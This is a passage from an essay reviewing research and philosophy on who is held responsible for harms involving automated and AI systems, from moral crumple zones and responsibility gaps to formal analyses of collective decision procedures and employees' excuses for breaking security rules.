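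One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that the plant's managers had ignored clogged filters that had been causing trouble for some time.

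In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, which stalled the plane. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them on other planes.

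Elish pointed out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard. Nobody certifies the handover itself, so under the official categories only the pilots could have failed.

Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. She claims that they received more blame than their control over events justified. Headlines are weak evidence for this, because they show what newspapers emphasised, not how much blame readers assigned. She also chose cases that illustrate her idea, though she gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the press blamed the computer. Its overdoses became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. A crumple zone therefore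 seems most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident that the operator appeared to have a chance to prevent.

This could happen for the reason Nyilasy and colleagues suggest. Their participants assumed that the human had more freedom than the AI, although they had no information about what she could do. The public could make the same assumption about a pilot or a safety driver, especially where the law already names that person as the one in charge.

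### Where the findings fit together

An overseer knows which of her buttons work, but an outsider may know only that a human was supervising. In the drone experiment, having only one working button made people feel less responsible. If a bank's software only let a loan officer accept the AI's figure, she would probably feel that the decision wasn't hers, but customers who knew nothing about the software would probably blame her for it. This is a prediction, since Faas and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to judge their overseers. If it is right, telling the public what the overseer could do should reduce the blame.

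The AI's role probably matters as well, and could explain why the two sets of studies disagree about whether AI makes people more lenient towards themselves than towards others. Delphi approved a specific selfish act, so people could cite its approval. The AI in the loan team shared the work, and nobody knew what it had done. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last study, people gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they gave Jo when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was human, so the AI made no real difference to this leniency. In Dong and Bocian's study of the selfish split, the leniency appeared only when the AI had approved it. No direct comparison between an AI adviser and an AI teammate has shown which explanation is right.

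Differences in rated responsibility may also be a poor guide to what people would do with something at stake, such as whom they would fire. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their own pay to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. They punished followers of selfish AI advice and of selfish human advice about equally, even though the kind of advice affected how responsible they thought the decision-maker was.

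Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "responsible". *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, that asked about eight meanings of the word. Participants blamed an AI and a human to a similar degree for the same decision, and held them similarly responsible for causing it. But they gave the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future obligations. They expected both to justify their decisions. *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) reports that people in a study of AI driving assistants gave the assistants some responsibility while still regarding them as tools. These two views are compatible if "responsible" means only having helped to cause something.

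Other conflicting findings are harder to explain. Hu and colleagues cite many studies in which people blamed AI less than humans, for instance over biased decisions or a pharmacist's errors. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites others in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, and concludes that it isn't clear which is the general rule. People may blame self-driving cars more for crashes because they expect the software to be safer than a human driver, but that wouldn't let us predict how they will judge an AI that rates security alerts.

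Joo's findings also differ from those of Nyilasy and colleagues on whether perceived mind affects blame. Joo's participants blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a mind. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last study, how much mind people saw in the AI teammate didn't predict how they divided responsibility. Joo gave the AI a personality, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues only measured what people already thought of it, and their scenarios differed in almost every other respect. A better test would be to give Jo's AI teammate a name and a personality and see whether people blame Jo less.

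## Can harm caused through an automated system be nobody's responsibility?

Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' loan studies could not answer that nobody was responsible for the error. Some philosophers think that answer is occasionally right when a machine is involved.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias began *The responsibility gap* with the way people share out responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator answers for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. If a man uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manual (for a candle, common knowledge) gives the operator control because it tells him what to expect. Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

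1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its makers and operators are therefore not responsible for harm it does in that situation.
4. Nobody else had enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

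One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to her company. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will approach the shortest average waiting time. But it learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes on the way. In a more worrying example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child.

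The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the manufacturer can predict that some passengers will be stranded, even if it can't predict which ones. Matthias replied that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't determine who is responsible. But we blame a drunk driver even though he doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Matthias also wrote that the designer of such a system must explicitly permit errors, so the designer should expect them.

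Matthias's medical example has the same difficulty. A program looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took less care to avoid false alarms. Matthias thought the programmer could not justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. The programmer's choice was probably a good one, but a healthy patient told she has cancer can reasonably ask him to defend it.

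Matthias also accepted that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost and blames no one. An accident like this is a responsibility gap only if there is a reason someone should answer for it.

### Killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, such as killing soldiers who have surrendered, when no person decided that it should. A human soldier who killed them would face trial for a war crime.

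Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility: the programmers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use, and the weapon itself. The programmers could neither predict nor control what the weapon learned from experience. The officer did not choose its targets, so Sparrow wrote that blaming him would sometimes mean blaming him for actions over which he had no control. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. The weapon itself could not be held responsible because nobody can punish a machine. According to Schieman, Sparrow took the rules of just war to require that someone be properly responsible for unjustified killing, and concluded that no autonomous weapon could satisfy them.

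Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so morality and law would have to deal with the responsibility gap, whereas Sparrow treated the gap as a reason not to use autonomous weapons.

The officer is the weakest point in Sparrow's case. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who can't control what the weapon does can still control the risk of harm by deciding whether to send it. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. A general who signed one could fairly lose his job after an atrocity. That wouldn't mean he had done anything wrong, but he would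 have a strong motive to find out what the weapon was likely to do before he signed.

### Four gaps and a fifth

Arguments about "the" responsibility gap are often about different problems. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. Sorting them into moral, legal and psychological problems, which the paper does not do, makes it clearer what would count as a solution to each.

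| Gap | What is missing | Example | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Moral, and legal where courts require fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis | Moral, often with a technical cause |
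| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A private contractor won't disclose why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits | Legal and political |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern | Mainly psychological |

The culpability gap is the only one of the four in which the harm may be nobody's responsibility. In the other three, somebody has a duty but isn't fulfilling it, or can't. If the manager should have looked into the side effects, she is responsible for them even though she doesn't feel responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a second form of this gap, in which people know their duty but lack the training or resolve to carry it out, such as soldiers whose superiors press them to use a new weapon illegally.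 Moral disengagement is more likely in this second form, because the soldiers already have a standard to evade.

The law can solve part of the problem without finding anyone at fault. A compensation scheme could pay the victims of AI accidents automatically, much as insurance and taxes already spread the cost of other accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes only settle who pays. A rich company may pay and carry on as before, and a scheme that pays out after harm does nothing about a developer who took a risk that happened to harm no one.

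Money may not satisfy the victims either. Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" in 2016 for cases where people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. This is a psychological problem first, because it depends on what people want, but it can easily become a moral one if they punish a scapegoat. Elish describes blame falling on pilots and plant operators, which shows how that might happen.

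Steven Kraaijeveld replies that the desire for retribution is a poor guide to who deserves blame, so leaving it unsatisfied is no real loss. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe this as a debunking argument. The argument may well show that people ought not to act on the desire, but it won't remove the desire, which is what creates the danger of scapegoating.

### The decision to use the machine

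People hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he had no control over the car by then, because he was in control when he started drinking. Many philosophers reply to Matthias in the same way, by tracing responsibility back to whoever chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the civilians it kills. They think the same of a manager at a car manufacturer who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions.

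This is called indirect responsibility, and it doesn't cover every case. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt imagines a company whose software rejects job applicants without human review and discriminates against a Black applicant. Usually the company or the developers would be indirectly responsible. But suppose the developers tested the software for bias and found none, a trusted independent body certified it, and the bias appears only for a rare combination of race and gender. Then it is hard to name anything anyone should have done differently.

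On this reply, either the people who deployed the system had reason to expect this sort of harm, and are responsible for risking it, or they took all reasonable care and the harm was an accident. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such an accident to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers did everything they should have. Nobody is culpable, and they think we can accept that if the technology reduces the overall risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible.

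Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are arguing about what it means for AI. They also fear that a standard of technical feasibility would leave engineers to judge their own work. They note that courts in medical cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about whether another doctor was negligent.

Anyone who still believes in culpability gaps has to explain how the rejected applicant differs from someone hurt by the bridge. One answer comes from Himmelreich's definition of a gap, quoted in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023), although he doubts that autonomous weapons create one. A gap exists when something that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did the same thing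 would have been. A recruiter who turned the applicant down because of her race and gender would be responsible, so by replacing him with software, the company has removed someone she could have blamed.

She has lost something, but that doesn't mean somebody deserves the blame. The company could foresee this loss, though, and if it automates a decision knowing that nobody will answer for the errors, it is responsible for at least that choice.

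### Can the organisation answer for it?

The applicant may not care which employee was at fault. She can take her complaint to the company, which can apologise, pay her and change the software. Schmidt gives the example of Volkswagen and Audi, which in 2018 admitted responsibility for supervisory failures in the emissions scandal and paid heavy fines.

An organisation can also have knowledge that no single member has. Suppose one team at the health insurer knew that the rating tool was poor on backup accounts, and another knew that those accounts could reach the medical files. No single employee knew enough to foresee the theft, but the company had the information to do so. Matthias's first premise might then excuse every employee but not the insurer.

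Whether an organisation can deserve blame is disputed. Himmelreich counts groups among the things that can act but can't be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can create culpability gaps without learning machines. Even if the insurer is to blame, its shareholders may bear a fine while the people who bought the tool and set the workload lose nothing.

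### No gap, or too many people?

Other philosophers reject Matthias's starting point. Daniel Tigard, as Oimann and Tollon describe him, follows Strawson in treating responsibility as a set of practices, such as blaming each other and asking each other for reasons, that people can adapt to new technology. On this view, whether someone is responsible depends on whether it is fitting to hold them responsible, so a machine can't create a responsibility gap just by reducing someone's control.

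Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who both held this view and believed in responsibility gaps. They conclude that much of the dispute is an old disagreement about responsibility rather than a new one about machines. The view challenges the idea that warranted responsibility is independent of what anyone thinks, but it has trouble with cases where a whole community is wrong. If most people began to blame small children for their actions, the children wouldn't become responsible. A defender can say that the blame wouldn't be fitting, but the obvious reason it wouldn't be is that small children lack understanding and control, which are Matthias's conditions.

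Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is too much responsibility. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable in this sense, even without being at fault, if they caused or helped to cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

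Suppose an autonomous car crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for this one, as must the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. In Kiener's view, adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility, so Carol is just as answerable as she would be without Dan.

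This creates a practical problem, because nobody can question everyone who contributed to a complex system, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests, as a partial solution, that those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. But he admits that theories of causation disagree about who contributed more.

An obvious objection is that Matthias asked who is to blame, but Kiener has shown only who must explain themselves. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. If everyone involved had to explain themselves, and the inquiry could still blame those it found at fault, it isn't clear what further responsibility would be needed.

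Some evidence supports him. Skitka's flight-simulation experiment suggests that being answerable can make people more careful, even without any threat of punishment. The psychology of shared decisions is less encouraging. Carol may be fully answerable, but if she knows that a dozen other people are too, she may well feel only partly responsible. People can therefore feel very little responsibility for a decision even when many of them are responsible for it.

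### What learning adds to many hands

Kiener's crash is an example of the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980 in relation to public officials and Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster was another example, and it involved no AI. Much of what people say about AI and responsibility is true of any large organisation, but automation increases the number of people involved. In public administration, for example, it moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts whom citizens never see. A self-driving car may also learn from the data of thousands of drivers who don't know they contributed to a crash.

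Learning makes a more important difference to what an inquiry can find. Investigators can read a conventional program line by line and, at least in principle, find the faulty instruction and the person who wrote it. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights adjusted during training. Matthias noted that people can examine it only by trying out test cases, and that even those results go out of date if the system goes on learning in use. So investigators of a learning system might trace every human contribution and find that each was careful, whereas the ferry's investigators found too many faults to divide up easily.

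Unpredictability alone doesn't explain the difference, though. A manager can't fully predict what her employees will do either, but when one of them does something terrible that nobody foresaw, that employee can be responsible for it.

### Should we welcome gaps?

If responsibility gaps do exist, they may have advantages. Danaher has argued that machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option does some wrong and whoever decides has to live with it. Mainz and colleagues go further, imagining a government that chooses between human officials and an AI to process applications for financial aid. Both make the same errors at the same rate, so some people in need will wrongly get nothing either way. But if officials decide, someone will also be responsible for each wrong, which is bad for that person.

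Being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person partly because it can lead to guilt, blame or dismissal. Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. They ask you to imagine that your daughter Anna and another person are in hospital after a fight in which one wrongly attacked the other. You would hope that Anna wasn't the attacker, even if nobody would ever find out. If doing wrong in itself makes a person's life worse, officials avoid that harm when using an AI leaves nobody responsible. They call this a *pro tanto* reason in favour of responsibility gaps, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, and accept that gaps may be best avoided in most real cases.

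They answer two objections. The first is that the AI would also deprive officials of the credit for good decisions. They reply that avoiding a wrong can matter more than doing an equal amount of good. The second is that taking decisions away from officials for their own benefit is paternalistic. They reply that this might be a reason not to do it, but the benefit would still exist.

The assumption that the errors would stay the same may be wrong. Guilt and the fear of blame are unpleasant, but they normally restrain people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. If nobody will answer for wrongful refusals, nobody has much reason to look for them, and the AI's error rate may never fall. In that case, relieving officials of guilt and fear would leave more applicants wrongly refused.

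The fight is also an unusual kind of wrong, because Anna would have attacked someone on purpose. An official who refuses an application because she was given misleading information has made a mistake but may have done nothing wrong, in which case using an AI would not save her from wrongdoing. If she was careless, the government could give her more time or better training, which would also help the applicant.

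Mainz and colleagues also assume, for the sake of argument, that a government can create a gap deliberately. If choosing the AI makes ministers indirectly responsible for its errors, the badness has only moved from the officials to the ministers. The argument is strongest when ministers have good grounds to trust the system and a refused applicant can easily get the decision explained and corrected. Such a reason might justify choosing one of two systems that were otherwise equally good.

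### An excuse that doesn't need to be true

The benefits officer can say "it was the algorithm, so it's nobody's fault" without knowing any of this philosophy, and believing it could make her feel better even if it is false. Mainz and colleagues mention a worry in the literature that people will hide behind the decisions of AI systems. The officer's excuse differs slightly from displacement or diffusion, because she denies that there is any responsibility to pass on or share.

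The belief that nobody would be responsible for an automated system's mistakes can also make people more careful. Someone who holds this belief before buying a system may decide not to buy it. Sparrow reasoned this way about autonomous weapons. After the harm is done, the belief is much more useful as an excuse.

The delegation experiments don't settle whether people use it that way. Tontrup and Sprigman looked at how responsible participants held ChatGPT, but believing that the AI is responsible is different from believing that nobody is. None of the experiments varied whether participants believed in a responsibility gap.

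In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give some participants a short text arguing that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, and give others a text arguing that the person who uses it is responsible. Everyone would then instruct a machine in the die-roll task. If the first group cheated more, the belief would have affected their decision to cheat. To find out whether the belief also reduces guilt afterwards, the researchers would have to give the texts to other participants who had already cheated and ask them how guilty they felt.

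## How can a decision procedure be checked for missing or shared responsibility?

A harm can be nobody's responsibility even if competent adults made every decision. This happens when a procedure divides a decision so that no single participant is responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish this responsibility gap from the one that worried Matthias, where a machine that can't bear responsibility does something a person would have had to answer for. Philosophers still disagree about the machine case, but anyone can look for the collective kind of gap in a procedure's rules once they have defined "responsible".

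Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and constructed cases against it. On Jiang and Naumov's strict reading, a person is counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if they had an action that would have guaranteed a good one whatever the others did. When people act in turn, each knows the earlier choices and takes them as given, so the action only has to guarantee a good outcome whatever the later choices are.

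A procedure has a gap if there is a bad outcome for which nobody is counterfactually responsible, and diffusion if there is one for which two or more people are. Diffusion here is a property of the rules, whereas the diffusion that psychologists study is a feeling, and either can occur without the other.

### Three procedures

Suppose the health insurer changes its network settings only if two reviewers approve, and someone proposes a change that would expose the medical files.

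| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A approves** | Harm: both responsible | Safe |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | Safe | Safe |

If both approve, each could have prevented the harm by rejecting the change, so the procedure has diffusion but no gap. Making B wait for A's decision doesn't remove the diffusion, because each can still stop the change alone. Jiang and Naumov point out that any procedure that has diffusion when people choose at the same time still has it when they choose in turn.

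Suppose an intruder is already in the network. The insurer can protect the files only if the analyst escalates the alert and the manager authorises a block.

| | Manager authorises a block | Manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst escalates** | Safe | Harm: nobody responsible if they act at the same time, the manager if he acts second |
| **Analyst doesn't escalate** | Harm: nobody responsible | Harm: nobody responsible |

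If the analyst and the manager act without knowing each other's choice, neither can guarantee safety alone, so all three harmful combinations belong to the gap. The gap is smaller, but still there, if the analyst goes first. If she escalates, the manager can guarantee safety, so he alone is responsible if he doesn't. If she doesn't escalate, nothing he does will help, and the case stays in the gap because she couldn't have guaranteed safety either.

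Jiang and Naumov give the example of clemency for a prisoner on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses and a DNA test later clears the executed prisoner, neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible for his death.

That is hard to accept, since the board turned him down. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, examines a second kind of responsibility, for "seeing to" an outcome. Roughly, a person has it if they could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that removed the last chance of avoiding it. The board is responsible in this sense, and so is an analyst who doesn't escalate. Whether the insurer's escalation rule has a gap therefore depends on which definition is used. But Shi also found that for some outcomes, nobody is responsible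 in either sense.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) keep the strict definition and ask who could have prevented the gap. If the analyst had escalated, the manager would have been responsible for any harm that followed, so they call the analyst second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Similarly, if nobody reviews a conference submission, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible.

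It has been proved that when a fixed number of people each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than that number. With three people, for example, someone is always responsible at the third order or lower. But a customer whose files were stolen may take little comfort in knowing that someone was ninth-order responsible.

In the last procedure, two teams each configure one end of a connection that carries security alerts. Either of two formats works, but the alerts get lost if the teams choose different ones.

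| | Team B uses the old format | Team B uses the new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A uses the old format** | Safe | Harm: nobody responsible if they choose at the same time, Team B if it chooses second |
| **Team A uses the new format** | Harm: nobody responsible if they choose at the same time, Team B if it chooses second | Safe |

If the teams choose without consulting each other, neither can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Team B chooses second and knows Team A's choice, Team B can always match it. Any mismatch is then Team B's responsibility alone, and the procedure has neither a gap nor diffusion.

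When three people choose in turn, who goes last can affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles. The judges will disqualify the team unless at least one of the men wears the same colour as Ann. If Ann chooses first, either man can save the team by matching her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

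### If an AI system moves last

Suppose an AI agent takes over Team B's work. Jiang and Naumov don't analyse this case, so what follows is inferred from their definitions. If the AI counts as a participant, the procedure still passes, because exactly one participant could have prevented each mismatch. But if an AI can't bear responsibility, nobody who could have guaranteed a match can answer for the lost alerts. Removing the AI from the participants brings back the gap, because Team A had no format that was certain to match.

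Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If Team A owns the AI and can dictate its format, Team A and the AI can count as one participant who could have guaranteed a match, so Team A is responsible. If Team A can't control the AI well enough to guarantee a match, the dispute over Matthias's argument still applies. An auditor has to decide who can bear responsibility before filling in the table.

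### Does somebody have to be a dictator?

One way to avoid both problems is to let one person decide everything. Several researchers have asked whether anything less will do.

For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure leaves no responsibility gap for either answer only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however the process unfolds, at some point one person can force either answer. In one of their examples, a dean can settle an unpopular question herself or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member can force the result, so none is counterfactually responsible for it. The dean is responsible whatever they decide, because she could have settled the question either way. She would also be responsible if she passed it to a computer program.

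The insurer's reviewers don't form an elected dictatorship, since neither can force an approval. Their procedure avoids a gap only because just one outcome in the table is classed as bad. If the proposed change would have fixed a dangerous flaw and both reviewers rejected it, nobody would be responsible for leaving the flaw in place, because neither could have guaranteed approval. A two-signature rule therefore produces diffusion when the harm comes from approving a change, and a gap when it comes from failing to approve one.

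Naumov and Tao found the same pattern in the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. A launch requires an order from the president and two officers turning keys 12 feet apart. If the missiles are launched, all three people are counterfactually responsible. If the country comes under attack and the president never orders a response, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure to retaliate.

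Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when two people act in turn, they can avoid sharing responsibility for either answer only if one of them is a dictator. With more people, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship to avoid diffusion.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reached a related result with a looser definition, under which a person is responsible if they contributed to an outcome and had an option that made contributing less likely. They studied gaps and "fragmentation", where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. A member of a hiring committee might be responsible for hiring another man but not for hiring another theorist. They showed that only a dictatorship can rule out both gaps and fragmentation, and they would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator.

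These results are less restrictive if a company cares only about particular harms. Jiang and Naumov found that many procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion if responsibility is counted only for bad outcomes.

It isn't obvious that a company should avoid diffusion. Jiang and Naumov consider it undesirable because it can lead to a "circle of blame". Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat much the same property as a safeguard. If at least two AI agents could each have prevented every possible harm, one faulty or rogue agent can't cause harm alone. Mohsen and Naumov also proved that if a company can achieve this by reassigning decisions, two agents are enough.

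Both views can be right, because a second reviewer, like the second signature at the benefits office, adds a chance to catch a mistake but may also reduce care. The table can't show whether the benefit outweighs any loss of care, or whether two AI reviewers built on the same model would miss the same mistake.

### Checking a large organisation

Every additional person with two options doubles the number of combinations, so twenty people produce more than a million and fifty produce more than a quadrillion. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe a procedure with a logical formula instead of a table, and ask how hard the formula is to check.

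Checking a decision procedure for diffusion of responsibility is Π₂-complete, and checking it for gaps is Π₃-complete. The numbers count alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". To rule out a gap, a checker must confirm that *for every* harmful combination of choices, *there is* a person with an action that would have avoided harm *for every* choice the later people could make. This takes three layers, and ruling out diffusion takes two. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other with the same pattern of layers. Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that no method can solve all such problems quickly.

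Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete, so by this classification it is easier than checking for gaps alone. Checking for higher-order gaps is harder, and Jiang and Naumov showed that each further order adds two layers.

A bank or hospital therefore can't count on software to quickly check whether any given rulebook, however large, makes somebody responsible for every possible harm. But these results concern the hardest cases, and a real procedure may be much simpler. If the last person to act knows everything that happened before and can always stop the harm, there is no gap in responsibility, and nobody needs to list every possible case.

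If someone has already written out every possible sequence of choices in a decision procedure, checking it is quick relative to the size of that description. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm for reassigning decisions also works on such a description. Writing one may be impossible for a large organisation, so it would be more practical to examine the few steps at which someone could still stop a serious harm.

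### What the definition leaves out

Requiring a strict guarantee makes these calculations possible but leaves out probability. An engineer who could have cut the risk of a disaster from 90% to 1%, but didn't, isn't counterfactually responsible, because a 1% risk would have remained. Braham and van Hees could hold her responsible, since they ask whether she had an option that made her contribution less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also deals with uncertain outcomes, and considers agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they might incur.

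The basic definition also leaves out what people know. In another example from Naumov and Tao, Alice hides the ends of a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. One of his choices guarantees the straw he wants, but he can't tell which, so it would be absurd to blame him for picking the other. Naumov and Tao therefore discuss stricter definitions, on which a person must also know how to prevent the outcome. The same excuse would apply to Team B if Team A had told it the wrong format.

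The tables don't show effort either. Braham and van Hees accept that a bank teller isn't responsible for a robbery if she could have stopped it only by seriously risking her life. The insurer's analyst faced no such danger, but she had little time for each alert, and a table with the options "escalate" and "don't escalate" can't show that.

Finally, the definition doesn't take duty into account. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, as a careful driver should, and a lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's table, the lorry driver couldn't have avoided the collision once the uncle braked, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on, so only the uncle is counterfactually responsible. If the table also gave the lorry driver the earlier option of keeping a safe distance, the lorry driver would be responsible too.

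## How do people excuse misuse and carelessness in cybersecurity?

Employers write security rules so that somebody is responsible for every password, file and alert. An employee who lends a colleague her password breaks such a rule on purpose, but she doesn't want an intruder to get in. If one does, she has been negligent. A ransomware gang, which locks a company's files and demands money to release them, commits clear misuse. Researchers have studied the excuses of both groups, but they have questioned many more employees than criminals.

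### Breaking the rules at work

Security rules can give people a reason to make excuses for breaking them. In *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) proposed that burdensome rules cause stress, that people cope with it by morally disengaging, and that disengagement makes them more willing to break the rules. They tested this idea by surveying 539 employees, who read short scenarios describing violations and rated both excuses for the violations and their own intention to commit them.

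People who accepted the excuses were much more likely to intend the violation. The survey's online appendix gives correlations of .57 to .63 for the three groups of excuses, higher than the correlation between moral disengagement and delinquency among the pupils Bandura studied near Rome.

The link between stress and excuses depended on the kind of stress. Employees who found the rules complicated accepted more excuses (correlations of .41 to .50), as did those who felt overloaded by them (.27 to .37). Uncertainty about the requirements was only weakly correlated with accepting excuses (.06 to .12), although employees reported more uncertainty than complexity or overload. Calling a rule complicated could itself be an excuse, since someone who has already decided to ignore the rule has a motive to describe it that way.

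The employees who accepted more excuses also scored lower on a separate measure of moral belief. Like the executioners who believed in capital punishment, some of these employees may not have thought the behavior was wrong, so they would have had no moral standard to disengage from.

The employees who accepted more excuses also expected less punishment. An excuse that eases guilt wouldn't prevent punishment unless the employer accepted it too, so some employees may have been rating how well each excuse would work on a manager. The correlations don't show whether these were excuses people give themselves or ones they expect to give someone else.

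The basic pattern has appeared in other workplaces. *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues, 2018) repeated the survey with 150 employees of a large academic institution in Canada and confirmed the original results. *The effects of moral disengagement and organizational ethical climate* (Chen, Chau and Li, 2019) used scenarios with 433 employees of Chinese companies and again found that disengagement predicted intended violations. The relationship was weaker in companies whose ethical climate centred on laws and rules, and stronger in those with an "instrumentalism-oriented" climate, meaning roughly that people put self-interest or the company's interest first.

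All three surveys measured what people intended to do. An employee may tell a researcher that she would share a password and then refuse when a colleague asks, or the reverse.

### Is diffusion the main excuse?

Hadlington, Binder and Stanulewicz (2021), in *Exploring the role of moral disengagement and counterproductive work behaviours*, scored the security awareness of 718 employees using 63 statements about what they knew of security rules, what they thought of them and how they behaved. The statements covered seven topics, including passwords, email and reporting incidents. Participants also completed a 24-statement scale of moral disengagement, with three statements for each of Bandura's mechanisms.

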